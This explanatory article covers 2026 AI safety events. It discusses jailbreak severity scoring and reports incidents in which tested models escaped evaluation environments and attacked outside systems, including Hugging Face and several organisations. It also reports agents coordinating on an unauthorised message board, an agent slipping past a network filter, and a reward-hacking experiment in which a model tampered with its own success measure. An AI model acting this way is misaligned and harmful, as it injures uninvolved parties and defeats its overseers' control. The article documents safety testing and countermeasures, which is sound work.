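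Anthropic's main claim, that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, was true but narrow. Officials and the public seem to have asked whether anyone could get forbidden help from the model at all. The answer, given in the system card, was yes, but "no universal jailbreak after 1,000 hours" was easier to remember.

The tests did not settle how to respond to a narrow jailbreak. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the planned release several times and that officials had not objected. Government testers had also taken part in the red-teaming. But there was no public agreement on how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify withdrawing the model. In April, the US government had left GPT-5.5 on the market despite AISI's universal jailbreak.

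Anthropic could have run the tasks from each successful jailbreak on weaker models before the release. Readers of the system card would then have known whether AISI's jailbreak provided unusual abilities or only help that was available elsewhere. Anthropic made this comparison for Amazon's findings, but only after the order.

A less publicised discovery is stronger evidence that testing failed. In August, Anthropic disclosed that nobody at the company had noticed a gap in one of its safeguards for eleven months. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, reports that the company then raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". Anthropic released several models during those months, so more than one round of testing apparently missed the gap.

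### Scoring a jailbreak

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it had begun developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores. The table applies the axes to Amazon's finding.

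| Axis | What raises the score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets help beyond what existing tools and models provide | Zero, if weaker models gave the same help |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets and types of attack | Probably low or moderate: several flaws, but one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs little effort or skill with language models to produce a working attack | Mixed: the request was simple, but people had to process most of the output |
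| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | High, especially after the press described it |

If the score on the first axis, capability gain, is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however simple or well known it is. Amazon's finding would therefore be informational if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. If the gain were even slightly above zero, the other three scores would count, and at least one of them is high. The rating depends almost entirely on a test that Anthropic ran itself.

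Assessors may raise a rating but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, if the jailbreak exploits a basic ability that the developer cannot soon repair. Moussouris's argument that nobody could properly fix the behaviour might justify a higher rating on those grounds, although she considered the behaviour valuable and not dangerous.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw before anyone else could have been very serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

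This is the right way to measure what one jailbreak adds, but the score depends on what other models can do. Anthropic expected other companies to have models of Mythos's class within six to twelve months, perhaps with weaker protection. A jailbreak that released the same abilities from Fable would then get a lower score, even though more attackers would have access to those abilities. A government concerned with the total danger would also need to track how capable the freely available models had become.

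*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a different set of axes. Two of them, how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on and how widely people can obtain it, resemble Anthropic's breadth and discoverability. A third is how dangerous the released material is. The fourth, depth, distinguishes a jailbreak that works on one question from one that works throughout a long agent task. This distinction is useful in cases like AISI's tests of Fable 5, where testers had a working jailbreak for single questions within hours but days later still could not reliably complete long tasks.

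The two plans differ more in who would do the scoring. CNAS wants two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess the risk. This would have supplied the independent comparison missing in June. Under Anthropic's plan, the developer would use the scale to decide how quickly to respond. Anthropic has promised to begin countermeasures immediately in the most severe cases. It also set up a team to watch for reports around the clock and a programme through which researchers can submit jailbreaks for Fable 5.

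### When the model under test is the attacker

To measure what a model can do in a cyberattack, testers switch off its safeguards and reward it for getting past obstacles. If it can reach the internet, it may attack people who have nothing to do with the test. This happened in at least three sets of evaluations in 2026:

| Tests | Internet access | What happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
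| OpenAI's, July | None intended | Agents escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents |
| Tests of Claude in an outside company's environment, from April | None intended, but open by mistake | Models gained access to three organisations' systems | Anthropic investigated after OpenAI's disclosure |
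| AISI's, disclosed in August | Deliberate | Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, including an attack through the software supply chain | AISI identified the incident itself |

OpenAI's case was the largest. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not find until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR, which investigated independently, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

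Anthropic's three breaches involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, according to the Anadolu Agency. In one, malicious software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. The earliest test took place in April, but Anthropic did not disclose the breaches until 30 July. Someone had left the connection open, so the models did not have to break out of the test environment.

#### Why it happened

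Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor security. The company had largely relied on the test environment's configuration as its only protection. It monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

The instructions made matters worse because testers had told Claude that it had no internet access, which contradicted the signs of a real network. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic suspects the models of motivated reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence of the real internet to fit the original story. It also found them reckless, because they took harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The company was still investigating how far the models had recognised that the systems were real.

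In one experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 flawed environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. The model then broke out of a simulated sandbox, attacked simulated companies and tampered with the measure of its own success. It had behaved far less badly in the same cybersecurity simulations before this training. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but not that it caused the real breaches. Several of Anthropic's public models also behaved much better in the simulations, so the simulations may have left out something that mattered in the real tests.

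The danger had been foreseen. In June, Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, but it rated the overall risk from such behaviour "very low". By August it had raised a similar rating to "low". AISI had been studying escapes from test environments since at least March, when it introduced a benchmark for them. In another AISI experiment, an agent inside a sandbox worked out which organisation was testing it and inferred the identity of one of its operators. But a stronger sandbox would not have prevented AISI's own incident, because the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

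### How testers changed their rules

Anthropic suspended outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It then added a classifier that monitors for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. If the classifier detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest cyber tests into better-isolated environments. Automated reviews of recent internal tests found that models had used some faulty configurations, but found no case of a model compromising an outside system.

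Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept new rules:

- By default, the test environment connects only to the model's own interface, and testers verify this before each evaluation.
- Before the evaluation, testers have the model look for ways out under close supervision, with no internet connection.
- They confirm that the task is solvable, since agents facing an impossible task often look for another way to succeed.
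- They tell the model which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains a clear rule even if the connection turns out to be open.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and stops the test if the model goes outside its limits.

These rules address the weak security and the misleading instructions. They can limit the damage from a model's motivated reasoning or recklessness, but they do not eliminate either trait. The monitor is probably the most important requirement, because a closed environment can have unknown flaws and some tests need a live connection. Outside testing resumed once the rules were in place.

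On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet its strengthened requirements, according to Reuters. It later suspended some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Despite these measures, there was another escape on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work in which its most capable models used tools, until it was confident that it had added enough protection. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

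AISI changed both what it tests and how it protects its tests. In September it tested in a complete simulation whether models would attack the software supply chain without being asked. According to The Next Web, GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off for Astra. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained. Three weeks later it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had carried out the attack in its own incident.

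Safer tests may also be less realistic. A criminal would not tell an agent to respect boundaries, and would not stop it when it found an unexpected route into a network. If the new instructions make a model more cautious, testers may underestimate what it could do for a criminal. They could measure the effect by running the same task in a sealed environment with and without the instructions.
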